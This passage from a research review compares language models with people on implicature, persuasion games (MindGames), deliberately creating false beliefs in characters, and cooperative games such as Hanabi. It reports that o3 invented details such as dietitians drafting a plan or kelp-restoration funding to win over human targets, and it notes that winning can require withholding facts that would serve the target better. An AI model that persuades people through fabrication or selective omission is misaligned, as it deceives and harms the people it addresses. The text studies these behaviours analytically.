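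One of the printed examples suggests what happens during the thinking. The model's reasoning about "Some elephants are mammals" starts from the fact that all elephants are mammals and concludes that "some" is still true in that case. It then treats this as a reason to call the sentence a good description of the facts, although a person who said it would sound as if they doubted that all elephants are mammals.

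### Where thinking helps

With thinking, the same models often got better at understanding other kinds of implied meaning. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on figurative language rose from 78.5% to 89.3%. Its accuracy rose 17.5 points on one set of indirect answers, such as "I've been so bored at work" in reply to a question about wanting a new challenge. On another set, it rose 6.5 points, which was not statistically significant.

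Thinking also helped with presuppositions, the things a speaker takes for granted. For example, someone who says "Anne has stopped smoking" takes for granted that she used to smoke. Thinking raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on presuppositions from 49.5% to 71.8%. Kou and colleagues also tested 14 models on a second set of presuppositions and on the indirect answers that had shown the larger gain. No model did significantly worse with thinking on either set.

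An indirect answer has no fixed implied meaning, so the listener has to infer it. For example, the listener may have to connect boredom at work with wanting a challenge, and a model can make that connection by writing out its reasoning steps. But "some" already suggests "not all" to most listeners, so further analysis can lead a model away from the usual reading.

These gains may not carry over to natural conversation. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) includes implicatures from recorded telephone conversations. In one, a speaker mentions living close to a golf course, which implies that they play there. People recognized 78% of these implicatures. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, recognized 60%, and all the others did worse than guessing. When Kou and colleagues ran this test on Qwen3-8B, thinking raised its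 score only from 36.0% to 38.7%.

Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues also tested whether models notice when a speaker takes an implicature back. For instance, a remark about "some places" implies "not all", but the speaker might then add "I think they all do that now". A model passed if it considered "not all" less likely after the addition. In Kou and colleagues' rerun, thinking raised Qwen3-8B's score on such sentences from 46.4% to 94.2% but lowered its recognition of the original implicature from 100% to 65.2%.

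### Predictions that failed

Kou and colleagues registered their predictions before the main experiments and report that several failed. They planned to test for an overall fall in enriched readings across "some", "or" and words such as "might" combined, but Qwen3-14B didn't change on that measure. The clear result, which covers only "some" and "or", is therefore narrower than the one they set out to find. They also predicted that thinking would make small models more literal and large ones less so, but Qwen3-32B had one of the largest falls in enriched readings.

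They also expected the literal reading to come from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the kind of training that produced DeepSeek-R1. But when the OLMo-3 models answered without thinking, their enriched readings of "some" fell from 75.6% to 39.7% before that stage, when the developers trained the model on written reasoning. Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone left enriched readings at 78.2%. In Tülu-3, most of the drop came when the developers trained the model on preferences between answers.

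The wording of the thinking didn't explain the change either. The researchers had predicted that models would switch to a literal interpretation after phrases such as "technically". But such phrases came before the change in only 20.6% of the Qwen3-8B runs that changed, and appeared in 39.1% of the runs that didn't.

The failed prediction about memory load is the most relevant to the comparison with people. The researchers put 2,048 words of unrelated text before each question and switched thinking off. Enriched readings of logical words fell from 22.6% to 14.2% in Qwen3-8B but rose from 14.5% to 20.9% in Qwen3-14B. However, the extra text is a poor match for the dot patterns, because the students had to remember the dots while they read the sentence and the models were told to ignore the text. The experiment tested distraction more than memory load, so it doesn't show how models would respond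 to the kind of load that makes people more literal.

Starting Qwen3-8B's thinking with a sentence about what the speaker intends only partly restored the enriched reading of "some". The rate of enriched readings rose from 0% to 12.8%, compared with 29.5% without thinking.

### Error or permissible reading?

Both readings of "some" are legitimate, and people don't agree on which one to use. Even with the easy dot patterns, Marty and Chemla's participants chose the enriched reading only about half the time. Individuals can be consistent, though. Only seven of De Neys and Schaeken's 56 students gave both kinds of answer under both loads. Lombardi and Lenci, in *Conversational Implicatures through the Lens of LLMs*, object to studies that assume one correct interpretation when human judgments vary so much.

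An enriched answer also doesn't prove that a model has understood the speaker. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B accepted every "not all" statement in their test, even without being shown what the speaker said. A model that becomes more literal may therefore be dropping a habit of accepting such statements. It may even be reasoning more carefully, since a single sentence such as "Some boys play" doesn't indicate whether the speaker knows about all the boys.

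Still, the literal reading can mislead. If an engineer who has read the full results says that some of the tests failed, a colleague will assume that others passed. An assistant that leaves open whether they all failed has missed part of what the engineer meant. But if the engineer has looked at only the first few results, the assistant is right to leave the question open.

Kou and colleagues tested this distinction with short scenarios in which the speaker had checked either every object or only some of them. A panel of annotators judged 24 of the scenarios and found "some" misleading in all 12 where the speaker had checked everything, and acceptable in the other 12. If longer thinking made models more careful about what the speaker knew, their answers to the two kinds of scenario should have moved further apart.

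Most models made little use of the speaker's knowledge. With thinking, Qwen3-32B's rate of enriched readings differed by only 4.2 points between the two kinds of scenario. The exception was gpt-oss-120b, whose rate differed by 84.0 points at low effort but only 62.5 at high effort. In that model, longer thinking weakened the link between what the speaker knew and what the model took the speaker to mean. Preferring literal readings is permissible, but it doesn't justify this weakening, because the scenarios gave the information needed to choose between literal and enriched readings.

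## What happens when a model must change someone's mind over several turns?

Misjudging what another person knows does more harm in a conversation than in a single answer, because it also affects what to say and ask next. Moore, Cooper and colleagues built a persuasion game, MindGames, to test how well players judge what someone else knows and decide what to say and ask. Reasoning models won far more often than people when they were told what the other player knew and wanted, but people won more often when players had to find this out for themselves.

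### One game

A persuader sends eight messages to a target and gets a reply to each. The target then chooses one of three proposals. In one of the five scenarios, a school is deciding whether to take meat off its lunch menu. Each proposal raises, lowers or doesn't affect the cost to the school, the students' choice of meals and the welfare of animals, which makes nine facts. The persuader sees all nine, but the target lacks some. The researchers tell the persuader which proposal to promote.

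In the main experiment, the target is a bot that likes, dislikes or is indifferent to a rise in each of the three things. It scores each proposal by adding a point for every effect it knows about and likes, and subtracting a point for every one it knows about and dislikes. It favors the proposal with the highest score, and if proposals tie, it stays with the one it favored first. The bot believes everything the persuader discloses and answers questions truthfully, but volunteers no information.

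The invented game below follows these rules. The persuader has to promote proposal A. The target dislikes higher costs and likes more choice and better animal welfare. The table shows how many points each effect is worth to the target and which four facts the target is missing.

| | Proposal A | Proposal B | Proposal C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Choice of meals | +1 | +1 (missing) | 0 |
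| Animal welfare | +1 (missing) | +1 (missing) | −1 (missing) |
| Total of the known facts | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total of all the facts | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The bot starts out favoring C. If the persuader discloses that A is good for animals, A ties with C and the bot stays with C. If the persuader also discloses that C is bad for animals, the bot switches to A. But if the bot also learns the two missing facts about B, it chooses B. To be sure of winning, the persuader has to disclose the facts about A and C and withhold the two about B. Winning therefore doesn't show that the persuader gave good advice, since B would have suited the bot better.

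The persuader can see what the target knows and wants in the revealed condition, but has to ask about this or infer it in the hidden condition. Moore and colleagues argue that a persuader can win consistently in the hidden condition only by asking about both the target's knowledge and preferences.

Strictly speaking, a persuader needs to know only the target's preferences. It can then mention every effect of A that the target will like and every effect of B and C that the target will dislike, and omit the rest. Repeating something the target already knows does no harm. Because the target is a bot that adds up points, no other selection of facts gives A a bigger lead over B or C, so the persuader wins whenever winning is possible. In the lunch game, a persuader needs to ask only one question about likes and dislikes to find the two facts worth disclosing.

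### What random disclosure would achieve

A persuader would win by luck much less than a third of the time, even though there are only three proposals, because the researchers designed every game so that the target favors a proposal other than the persuader's both at the start and when it has all the information.

They calculated the chance for a persuader who discloses facts at random. Of the nine facts, two are necessary, two are harmful and five make no difference. The persuader picks from the nine *n* times and may pick the same fact more than once. Each pick avoids the harmful facts with probability 7/9, so all *n* picks avoid them with probability (7/9)^n.

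If that happens, every pick came from the remaining seven facts. The chance of never picking a particular necessary fact is then (6/7)^n, and the chance of picking neither of them is (5/7)^n. Adding the chances of missing each necessary fact counts the cases where both are missing twice, so the formula adds those cases back once:

P(win) = (7/9)^n × [1 − 2(6/7)^n + (5/7)^n]

For six disclosures, the first factor is 0.221 and the second is 1 − 0.793 + 0.133 = 0.340. Their product is 7.5%, and any other number of disclosures gives a lower figure. A persuader who never repeated a fact could do only slightly better, reaching 7.9% at most.

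A persuader could beat 7.5% without thinking about the target, by praising A and criticizing its rivals according to common sense. That strategy fails when the target has unusual preferences, which is often the case. In one printed game, the target dislikes student achievement, teacher satisfaction and economic competitiveness.

### People and models in 2025

Moore and colleagues recruited 124 people in the United States, who played up to five games each and earned an extra dollar for every win. Five models played 200 games in each condition. The table shows how often the bot chose the persuader's proposal.

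| Persuader | Revealed | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| People | 22% | 29% |
| o1-preview | 78% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 70% | similar to o1-preview |
| GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models | 20% or less | similar to o1-preview |

The paper's figures for o1-preview in the hidden condition appear to conflict. It reports that the model scored 11 points below people, which implies 18%, but also 68 points below its own score in the revealed condition, which implies 10%. Moore gave the figure as 18% in a summary on Bluesky. That is also closer to the 20% that the paper reports for the standard game when comparing it with other versions.

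The two reasoning models, o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1, won the revealed games more than three times as often as the ordinary models. This is one of the largest gaps between reasoning and ordinary models on any social task, but the models also differ in training. GPT-4o did some thinking too, because every model was prompted to write a chain of thought of up to 300 characters, or roughly 70 tokens, before each message. The revealed condition therefore compares models that could think at length with models that had room for a few short sentences of thought.

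People scored 7 points lower when the target's mental state was revealed than when it was hidden, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers reran the revealed condition later because of an error, so the two groups didn't play at the same time. Individual scores varied widely, from no wins to all five games.

### Asking before telling

The researchers counted the games in which a persuader asked about everything the target knew and wanted. People did this in about 40% of hidden games, and the models did so in 0% to 23%. According to *Mind Games* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), an introduction published with the game's code, the only model that seemed to seek information this way was one of the Llama models, while o1-preview did so very rarely.

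In hidden games, people disclosed an average of about 0.5 facts in their first message, and o1-preview disclosed about 2.3. People asked about roughly one of the target's three preferences and 1.7 of the facts it might know, while o1-preview asked about 0.6 of each.

This patience helped later in the game. None of the people had persuaded the target after one message, but 20% had by the third and 29% by the eighth. The models did about as well after one message as after eight.

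Disclosing too much can also make a game unwinnable. Once the bot has learned enough to choose the proposal that suits it best, no further fact will change its choice. O1-preview made the game unwinnable in this way in about an eighth of hidden games but almost never in revealed ones.

O1-preview won 18% of 200 hidden games, far more than the 7.5% that random disclosure wins at most. This casts doubt on Moore and colleagues' conclusion that when o1-preview won, it had mostly disclosed the right facts by chance. It may have learned something from partial questions, which the strict count leaves out, or from the bot's replies, which sometimes include the bot's current ranking. It may also have relied on common-sense assumptions that happened to fit some of the targets.

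### Making it easier to ask

To find out why the models failed, Moore and colleagues changed the hidden game in four ways and had the models play 20 games of each version. People didn't play these versions.

In one version, the other player was an automated system that approves scientific experiments, and the instructions avoided words such as "think" and "believe". Another added a hint that the persuader might ask what the target likes and knows. A third included a complete example of a well-played game. The last replaced free conversation with a menu that let the persuader disclose facts or ask what the target likes, what it knows, or how it ranks the proposals.

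O1-preview's success rose from about 20% to 60% with the example and to 80% with the menu. With so few games, the true rate behind the 80% could be between about 58% and 92%, but even the bottom of that range is about three times its normal hidden score. DeepSeek-R1 improved only with the menu. GPT-4o and the Llama models didn't improve in any version, although in some cases they asked about everything in every game.

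The ordinary models therefore seem to have struggled because they couldn't use the information even when they had it, which fits their low scores in the revealed condition. O1-preview could use the information but seems to have struggled because it rarely collected it.

The hint told o1-preview that it could ask questions, and it asked more often, but Moore and colleagues found that such prompting didn't raise success. Overlooking the option to ask therefore doesn't fully explain the model's failures. Besides reminding the model to ask, the menu explained how the target would respond to each type of question, returned exact values instead of sentences, and let the persuader ask everything in a single turn. Any of these could have contributed to the gain.

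The version with the automated system is the study's closest equivalent to a matched control without minds. If o1-preview's trouble were specific to thinking about other people, it should have found this version easier. But Moore and colleagues mention gains in success only for the example and the menu. This suggests that o1-preview had general difficulty collecting information before acting, although 20 games are too few to rule out a modest improvement.

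### A newer model against the same bot

In *Large language models persuade without planning theory of mind*, Moore, Overmark and colleagues (2026) tested o3, a more advanced OpenAI reasoning model. They compared o3's games against the bot with the human games from 2025, then ran two experiments in which people played the target. The table shows the success rates, with the number of games in brackets.

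| Target | Persuader | Revealed | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | People | 22% (199) | 29% (202) |
| Bot | o3 | 65% (about 200) | 6% (about 200) |
| People with assigned preferences | People | 35% (62) | 34% (44) |
| People with assigned preferences | o3 | 66% (35) | 51% (43) |
| People with their own preferences | People | 54% (48) | 37% (57) |
| People with their own preferences | o3 | 94% (18) | 43% (23) |

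In both conditions, o3, a newer reasoning model, did worse against the bot than o1-preview did. Chance alone would not easily produce either difference.

O3 failed in a different way from o1-preview. In hidden games it asked an average of 4.7 questions, not far behind people's 6.1, but it disclosed 5.3 facts to their 2.5. In one published transcript, o3 spent three messages arguing that its proposal would speed up AI development and increase public trust. In the fourth message it asked the target bot about its preferences and learned that the bot disliked both.

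In hidden games, o3 did no better than the formula for random disclosure would predict. Five random disclosures would win 7.4% of games, and o3 won 6%. People won 29%, while two or three random disclosures would win only 2% to 5%. In the revealed condition, o3 disclosed about four facts per game and won 65% of games, compared with about 7% for random choice, so it chose facts well once it knew what the target wanted. The random-disclosure figures are approximate because they apply the formula to averages.

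### Causal and associative theory of mind

Moore and colleagues explain the contrast by distinguishing two kinds of theory of mind. Someone with a causal theory of mind treats beliefs and desires as hidden causes of behavior. For example, a friend might refuse to pet a cat because they believe it scratches, and telling them the cat is gentle should change their decision. Someone who reasons this way will notice when they don't know a cause and ask about it.

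An associative theory of mind links observable things, such as a type of argument and the response it usually gets. It can predict behavior in familiar situations without representing what causes it. An associative persuader should therefore do well when it is told the target's preferences and badly when it has to discover them. A causal persuader should do well in both cases. O3's scores fit the associative pattern and people's scores fit the causal one, though people's success rate was low, so many of them failed in both conditions.

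The revealed condition requires little causal understanding, because a persuader can win by sorting the nine facts into those that help its case and those that hurt it. High scores in this condition are therefore weak evidence that a model understands how beliefs produce choices.

But low scores in the hidden condition are also weak evidence that a model lacks this understanding. With the menu, o1-preview won 80% of hidden games, though it still had to choose questions and act on the answers. A purely associative system might manage this because the menu gives the procedure. Or o1-preview might have had the necessary understanding but failed to apply it unprompted, much as Street and colleagues describe for some people with autism. We can't tell which is true from the game's results. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the scores don't identify a single mechanism, and that limits on planning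 or working memory could also produce them.

Their 2025 paper argues that failing to ask should count as a failure of theory of mind, because knowing which question to ask requires a model of the other person that includes what is still unknown about them. This is a reasonable view of social skill in daily life, where nobody supplies a list of questions to choose from. It is less helpful for explaining the failure, because people also fail to seek information when no other mind is involved, as when a plumber replaces a boiler without first finding the leak.

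### Persuading people

The follow-up's other two experiments replaced the bot with people. In the first, the researchers assigned each target a set of preferences and paid a bonus for choosing the proposal that best matched those preferences. In the second, they surveyed the targets to learn their real preferences.

O3 did at least as well as human persuaders in every condition, but its leads were statistically significant only in the revealed conditions. Its leads of 17 and 6 points in the hidden conditions were not significant, although the paper's abstract says that models outperformed people "across all conditions". After a correction for the number of tests, o3's lead in the revealed condition with real preferences also narrowly misses significance.

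These samples are small because the researchers excluded many games. They had planned 200 games per condition for both experiments but lowered that to 100 when too many participants dropped out. Of the 413 games with assigned preferences, they excluded 47 that the players hadn't finished and 182 in which the target's first choice didn't match the assigned preferences, which left 184. Of the 422 games with real preferences, they kept 146.

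With real preferences, the researchers also excluded a larger share of o3's finished games (about three quarters) than of the human persuaders' games (about half). Targets made their first choice before reading any message, so o3 can't have caused the mismatch, but the remaining targets may differ between the groups. When the researchers put the excluded games back, o3's lead in the hidden condition with real preferences became statistically significant, so the exclusions don't seem to have created its advantage.

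The researchers also worked out what the bot would have chosen given the same information. In hidden games with assigned preferences, o3 persuaded 51% of people but would have persuaded the bot in only 2% of games. For human persuaders, the figures were 34% and 2%. People who can plan around another player's beliefs apparently don't try to when talking to another person.

Moore and colleagues offer several reasons why people were easier to persuade than the bot. If two proposals were equally good for the target, the bot kept its original favorite, while a person could do the persuader a favor without losing anything. In 20% of the games with assigned preferences, the human target and the bot made different choices of equal value. In another 19%, the person made a better choice for themselves than the bot would have, because some games had an option that suited both players.

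Human targets also volunteered information about what they wanted, so persuaders asked fewer questions. O3 asked 4.7 questions per hidden game against the bot and 0.4 against people with assigned preferences. Persuaders who used this information well should have picked facts that also convinced the bot, but neither o3 nor the human persuaders did. Both must have relied partly on persuasion that doesn't work on the bot, such as rhetoric or getting the target to care about different things.

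The printed conversations suggest that invented details are another reason. O3 tells one target that dietitians helped to draft its lunch plan, and another that 2% of an ocean-energy project's revenue will pay for restoring kelp beds and coral. The game's facts only cover whether something rises, falls or stays the same, so o3 must have made these details up. The bot ignores such claims, but a person may believe them. A persuader can therefore win someone over with attractive falsehoods without knowing what that person believes.

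Moore and colleagues also suggest that o3 succeeded by providing a large amount of information, but their analysis gives this little support. When preferences were assigned, the number of facts disclosed had no clear relationship with success, and longer messages were associated with less success. However, o3's messages were about three times as long as people's, so the effect of length is hard to separate from the effect of the persuader.

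### What memory load can explain

Moore and colleagues concede that a persuader may have to keep track of up to seventeen pieces of information, which could lower scores. They don't list the seventeen, but nine facts, the five that the target already knows, and the target's three preferences would add up to that number. They also suspect that many people had trouble just reading and understanding the instructions.

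Memory is a plausible explanation for the reasoning models' lead in the revealed condition. The persuader is given all the information it needs, but it has to check each fact against the target's preferences and remember which ones to leave out. A persuader that doesn't see the simple rule has more to check, because the four missing facts allow sixteen combinations of disclosures. A reasoning model can work through all of this in writing, whereas GPT-4o's 300 characters were too few to copy out the nine facts.

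Small errors would be enough to produce the gap. If a persuader must treat all four missing facts correctly and errors compound as in the earlier arithmetic, 94% accuracy on each fact gives a 78% chance of winning, and 67% accuracy gives 20%. The reasoning models could therefore have won so many more revealed games without understanding other minds any better.

The same explanation applies to people's 22%, since they had to do this sorting in their heads or on whatever paper they had nearby. Moore and colleagues think a lighter working-memory load would raise people's scores in both conditions and might reveal a difference between them.

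However, they go too far in inferring from o1-preview's nearly perfect score on revealed games that the game places no working-memory demands on reasoning models. O1-preview lost 22% of its revealed games and o3 lost 35%. Some of those losses may well have come from mistakes in tracking the facts.

Memory is a much less convincing explanation for the results in the hidden condition. A persuader has the least to remember at the start, when the facts and instructions are in front of it and there is no conversation yet. Yet o1-preview disclosed more than two facts in its first message, while people, whose memory is far more limited, opened with questions.

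The result with the menu supports the same conclusion. The menu leaves the number of facts, preferences and gaps in the target's knowledge unchanged, and its instructions are long. If o1-preview had failed because it couldn't keep track of so much, it should have failed with the menu too. The menu may have reduced the load a little, since exact values are easier to use than conversational replies. But o1-preview had to collect those values itself and still did about as well as when the researchers gave it everything.

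A model's memory of its own plans could still matter. At each turn, the researchers gave o3 only the messages from the current game, apparently without its thinking from earlier turns. A person who decides to ask three questions before disclosing anything can remember that plan, whereas o3 would have had to form it again each turn. This could explain why a model abandons a good strategy halfway through, but not why its first message is already an attempt to persuade.

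### Planning, the bot and the scoring

Difficulty with planning would explain more of the pattern. Arguing for proposal A looks like a step toward the goal, but asking a question brings no immediate progress, so a persuader has to see that the answer will make a later message more effective. This would explain the poor first messages, the lack of improvement over eight turns and the benefit of seeing a complete game. It would also explain a failure with the automated system, where the same planning problem arises. It remains unclear whether models plan badly in general or only when part of the situation is unknown.

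The bot's behavior may have made the problem worse. Human speakers usually volunteer relevant information, and language models learn from their conversations, so a model might reasonably expect a partner who disagrees to say why. The bot instead repeats what it has been told or gives a stock reply. Moore and colleagues accept that this may put persuaders who rely on cooperation at a disadvantage. But people expect cooperation too, and they adapted. The comparison with the bot's choices also showed that giving o3 more cooperative partners didn't improve its choice of facts.

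Scoring errors are another possibility. GPT-4o classified each message by whether it contained a question or a disclosure, and the bot's reply depended on that classification, so a persuader whose question was missed got a useless reply. In the follow-up, one person checked 74 of the 9,088 messages. GPT-4o had missed 8 of 34 messages with disclosures and 3 of 17 with questions, and it had wrongly detected only one question.

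These errors probably made every persuader lose some games, but they can't explain a drop from 65% to 6%. The same classifier processed o3's messages in the revealed condition, where o3 won most of its games. Missed questions matter more in the hidden condition, but a persuader has eight turns to repeat them. The classifier can't account for much of o1-preview's gain with the menu either. The menu bypassed the classifier, but o1-preview had already won 78% of revealed games when its messages went through the classifier.

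The limit on message length may have affected models more than people. The game stopped people from typing more than 300 characters, but it cut off the models' messages at that length. In the printed games, some of o1-preview's messages break off partway through a closing question. The researchers may therefore have undercounted how often it tried to ask questions, though a question at the end of a message often comes too late if the message has already disclosed two facts.

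None of these experiments varied a model's thinking budget. O3 ran at its default settings, and the researchers compared o1-preview only with other models. With more thinking time, o3 might have asked first, or it might only have produced more elaborate arguments for proposal A. To find out, researchers could run o3 at low and high effort in both conditions. If extra effort raised only the revealed score, it would be helping o3 keep track of the information it was given. If it also led o3 to ask before disclosing, it would be improving the part of the game in which people did better. Researchers could also avoid the classifier and the bot's stock replies by using a task without conversation, as in the experiments by Slater (2026), where GPT-5 has to change what others believe by moving people and objects.

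## Do other multi-step social tasks show the same pattern?

In MindGames, reasoning models did well when they had all the information and badly when they had to ask for it. Other interactive tasks can test whether this holds more widely, because some give players all the information they need and others give only part of it.

### Creating a belief without talking

In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues gave players a task that involved no persuasion or questions. The characters go where the player sends them and believe only what they have observed. For example, a player might have to get Olivia to the cafeteria and a laptop to reception, with Olivia believing that the laptop is in the break room. The solution is to bring Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send her to the cafeteria, and then take the laptop to reception.

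Players can also put objects into containers or change an object's properties, such as a laptop's battery charge. Some goals involve second-order beliefs. The researchers combined 24 basic goals into 120 sets of one to three goals and placed each set in five settings, including a hospital and a wedding reception. Six models attempted all 600 tasks, with up to 4,096 tokens of thinking per step, and 40 people attempted 15 tasks each.

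The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, calculated from the paper's counts and statistics. In a false-belief task, at least one character ends up mistaken. Only the models took the question version, in which they read a story where the same goals are met and had to answer a question about every fact in those goals.

| Player | False-belief tasks | True-belief tasks | False-belief tasks, question version |
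|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80% | 88% | 77% |
| People | 55% | 89% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48% | 64% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 77% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34% | 69% | 84% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.2% | 88% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 86% | 7% |

GPT-5 was the only model to beat people, and only on the 440 false-belief tasks. Sonnet 4.5's 7-point deficit on these tasks could be due to chance.

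The two Haiku models, both from 2024, did about as well as people on true-belief tasks but completed only one false-belief task between them. Slater and colleagues argue that true-belief tasks still require theory of mind, because the player has to make sure the characters see the relevant events. The Haiku scores suggest that these tasks require very little theory of mind. A player who makes the listed facts true while everyone watches would probably complete many of them.

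To create a false belief, the player has to stop someone from seeing something. Slater and colleagues consider it a good sign for safety that models do worse at this than at creating true beliefs. But for GPT-5, the most capable model they tested, the difference was only 8 points, compared with 35 for people.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of thinking, because the researchers didn't vary any model's thinking budget. The Haiku models predate Anthropic's option to turn thinking on or off, but they are also older and smaller than the other models.

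### Several goals at once

Extra goals give a player more to remember and more ways for one step to undo another. Suppose Liam has to believe that the laptop is in the break room when it is really at reception, and Olivia has to believe that Liam is at reception when he is really in the cafeteria. Each goal is easy alone, but Olivia has to see Liam at reception, and if the laptop is already there, he will see it. So the player has to show Olivia that Liam is at reception, send her away, let Liam see the laptop in the break room, send him to the cafeteria, and only then move the laptop. A player who fails may have forgotten a goal or planned badly, and the score is the same either way.

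Slater and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which each extra goal multiplied Sonnet 4.5's odds of completing a false-belief task by about 0.41. In their reference setting, a government building, that gives success rates of about 67%, 45% and 26% for one, two and three goals. GPT-5's corresponding rates are 89%, 79% and 63%.

Compounding errors could explain much of this decline. If each goal succeeded or failed independently, Sonnet's 67% on one goal would become 44% on two and 30% on three, and GPT-5's 89% would become 79% and 70%. Any added difficulty from combining goals would therefore account for only a few percentage points. GPT-5 also completed 58% of false-belief tasks with four or five goals, within the 55% to 62% range expected from compounding. These comparisons are rough because the statistical model assumes a smooth decline.

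### Acting and answering

The question version tests whether a model can follow the same beliefs without having to create them. Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro passed more than 80% of these tasks but scored 33 to 50 points lower when they had to act. They could usually work out who believed what in a finished story, so their failures probably came more from planning than from tracking beliefs.

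GPT-5 did about equally well at acting and answering, but it often passed different tasks in the two versions. It passed 74 tasks only by acting and 62 only by answering, and it failed 28 in both versions. If its failures in the two versions were unrelated, it would have failed about 21 tasks in both. Slater and colleagues suggest that training models to act as agents may make them better at tasks in that format. A task with many steps also gives the model a new thinking allowance at each step.

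They also report that GPT-5 was more sensitive to the setting than people were. Across the five settings, its overall success rate had a standard deviation of 4.7 points, compared with 1 point for people. However, its standard deviation on false-belief tasks was 4.1 points, and with 88 tasks per setting, chance alone could produce about 4.3. The variation was larger on true-belief tasks, so the evidence for sensitivity to setting comes mainly from those tasks.

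### How the interface affects human scores

The human score depends heavily on how people took the test. In a pilot, participants did unexpectedly badly on a text version like the one the models received. Slater and colleagues suspected that the format was unfamiliar, so they built a display where participants clicked and dragged people and objects between rooms and could see a log of their own earlier actions.

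The display probably also reduced how much people had to remember. They could see where everyone was, while a model working from text had to track positions through a series of actions. The log gave people the same access to past actions that the models had. But neither the display nor the log listed what the characters believed, so people still had to work out who had seen each move.

The researchers also excluded anyone who couldn't complete two practice tasks within five attempts each, so the 55% is the score of people who passed this screening and had a helpful display. With text alone, GPT-5's lead would probably have been larger, but some of it would have come from the interface.

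Time limits can put people at a further disadvantage. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), people and models played rock-paper-scissors against programs that reasoned to different depths about their opponent. GPT-5 scored higher than people at every depth, and it did better against more sophisticated programs, while people did slightly worse. But people had three seconds per move and had to remember earlier rounds, whereas GPT-5 had the history in its prompt.

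In the same study, people and GPT-5 played 150 rounds as an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk while a computerized employer chooses whether to inspect. People had four seconds per choice, yet their average of 0.545 points per round was not significantly different from GPT-5's 0.533. The history in the prompt should have helped GPT-5 at least as much in this longer game, so better memory alone doesn't guarantee a lead over people.

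GPT-4.1, an ordinary model, earned 0.371 points per round. When Sohail and colleagues had it predict the employer's choice once per round and used the best reply to that prediction as its move, it earned 0.556, level with GPT-5.

### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

Ordinary models often fail to turn a prediction into a good move on their own. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguish literal theory of mind (predicting what someone will do) from functional theory of mind (adapting to it). They had models play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a partner that always made the same move. Llama 2 70B predicted 97% of the partner's moves correctly, but it earned 0.97 points per round less than the best possible play, while random moves would earn 1 point less.

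The reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-32B fell short by only 0.07 points, slightly less than a simple learning program did, although it predicted just 64% of its partner's moves when asked. A spectator test would therefore have underestimated how well it adapted.

The reasoning model did not succeed with every partner. In rock-paper-scissors, it lost 0.91 points per round against a partner that reacted to the player's previous move, while the learning program lost 0.22. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player chooses whether to cooperate or defect, the model lost 4.8 points per round and the program lost 0.25, yet the model predicted 89% of the partner's moves. Defecting always earns more points in the current round, but it makes this kind of partner defect in the next, so a good player has to plan ahead. In a third game, which rewards coordination, the reasoning model did better than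 the program.

Long histories may contribute to such failures, but the evidence comes from an older, non-reasoning model. Riemer and colleagues told Llama 3 70B what its partner was about to do, which made the record of earlier rounds unnecessary. Removing that record cut the model's losses in the prisoner's dilemma from 0.84 to 0.21 points per round, but raised them in rock-paper-scissors from 0.24 to 1.28.

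*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of thinking. It compares Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without thinking, and DeepSeek-V3 with R1. In all three pairs, the thinking version scored higher on strategic depth, which the study measured partly with a game about guessing how far other players will reason. The effect on cooperation varied. R1 was more cooperative than V3, while thinking barely changed Gemini's cooperation. A higher depth score doesn't necessarily mean a better understanding of others, since a player who reasons many steps further than everyone else can lose such a game.

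### Supplying the record in Hanabi

In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players see everyone's cards except their own. They give one another a limited number of clues about color or number and try to play the cards in order, for a maximum of 25 points. A good clue depends on what the other player already knows, and clues accumulate over the game, so Hanabi combines social inference with a heavy memory load.

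Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, had each of 17 models play in teams of two to five copies of itself. In the basic version, the prompt listed the visible cards and what each player had learned directly from clues. An assisted version added every color and number each card could still be, strategy advice, and an instruction to estimate probabilities. In a notebook version, the model had to work out the possible colors and numbers itself and write them down for its next turn.

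Reasoning models generally scored above 13 in the basic version, and ordinary models scored below 10. The gap widened in the assisted version, which gave models an extra record to help them keep track of the clues. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 2.9 points, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking lost 4.1 and the GPT-4.1 models lost an average of 2.4. The record helped only models that could reason with it, which suggests that losing track of the clues wasn't the only reason ordinary models lagged. However, the longer instructions may have confused the ordinary models, so this isn't a pure test of memory.

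The researchers gave the notebook version to four reasoning models. Compared with the assisted version, o3 scored about 1.2 points lower, Grok-3-mini 2.1, and o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 3.7 each. Having to keep track of the game therefore lowers scores even for models that think at length.

The best reasoning models averaged about 15 to 18 points when they were given the game program's deductions, while experienced human players typically score about 18 to 23. Memory doesn't explain why people still did better, because they usually have to make and remember their own deductions.

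Size and built-in thinking also matter less after training on a task. Ramesh and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that has no thinking mode on ratings of moves from o3's games. Its score in the assisted version rose from about 5 to 12, which was within about 3 points of o4-mini's score. GPT-4.1, the best ordinary model, scored 8.

### Setting aside what one knows

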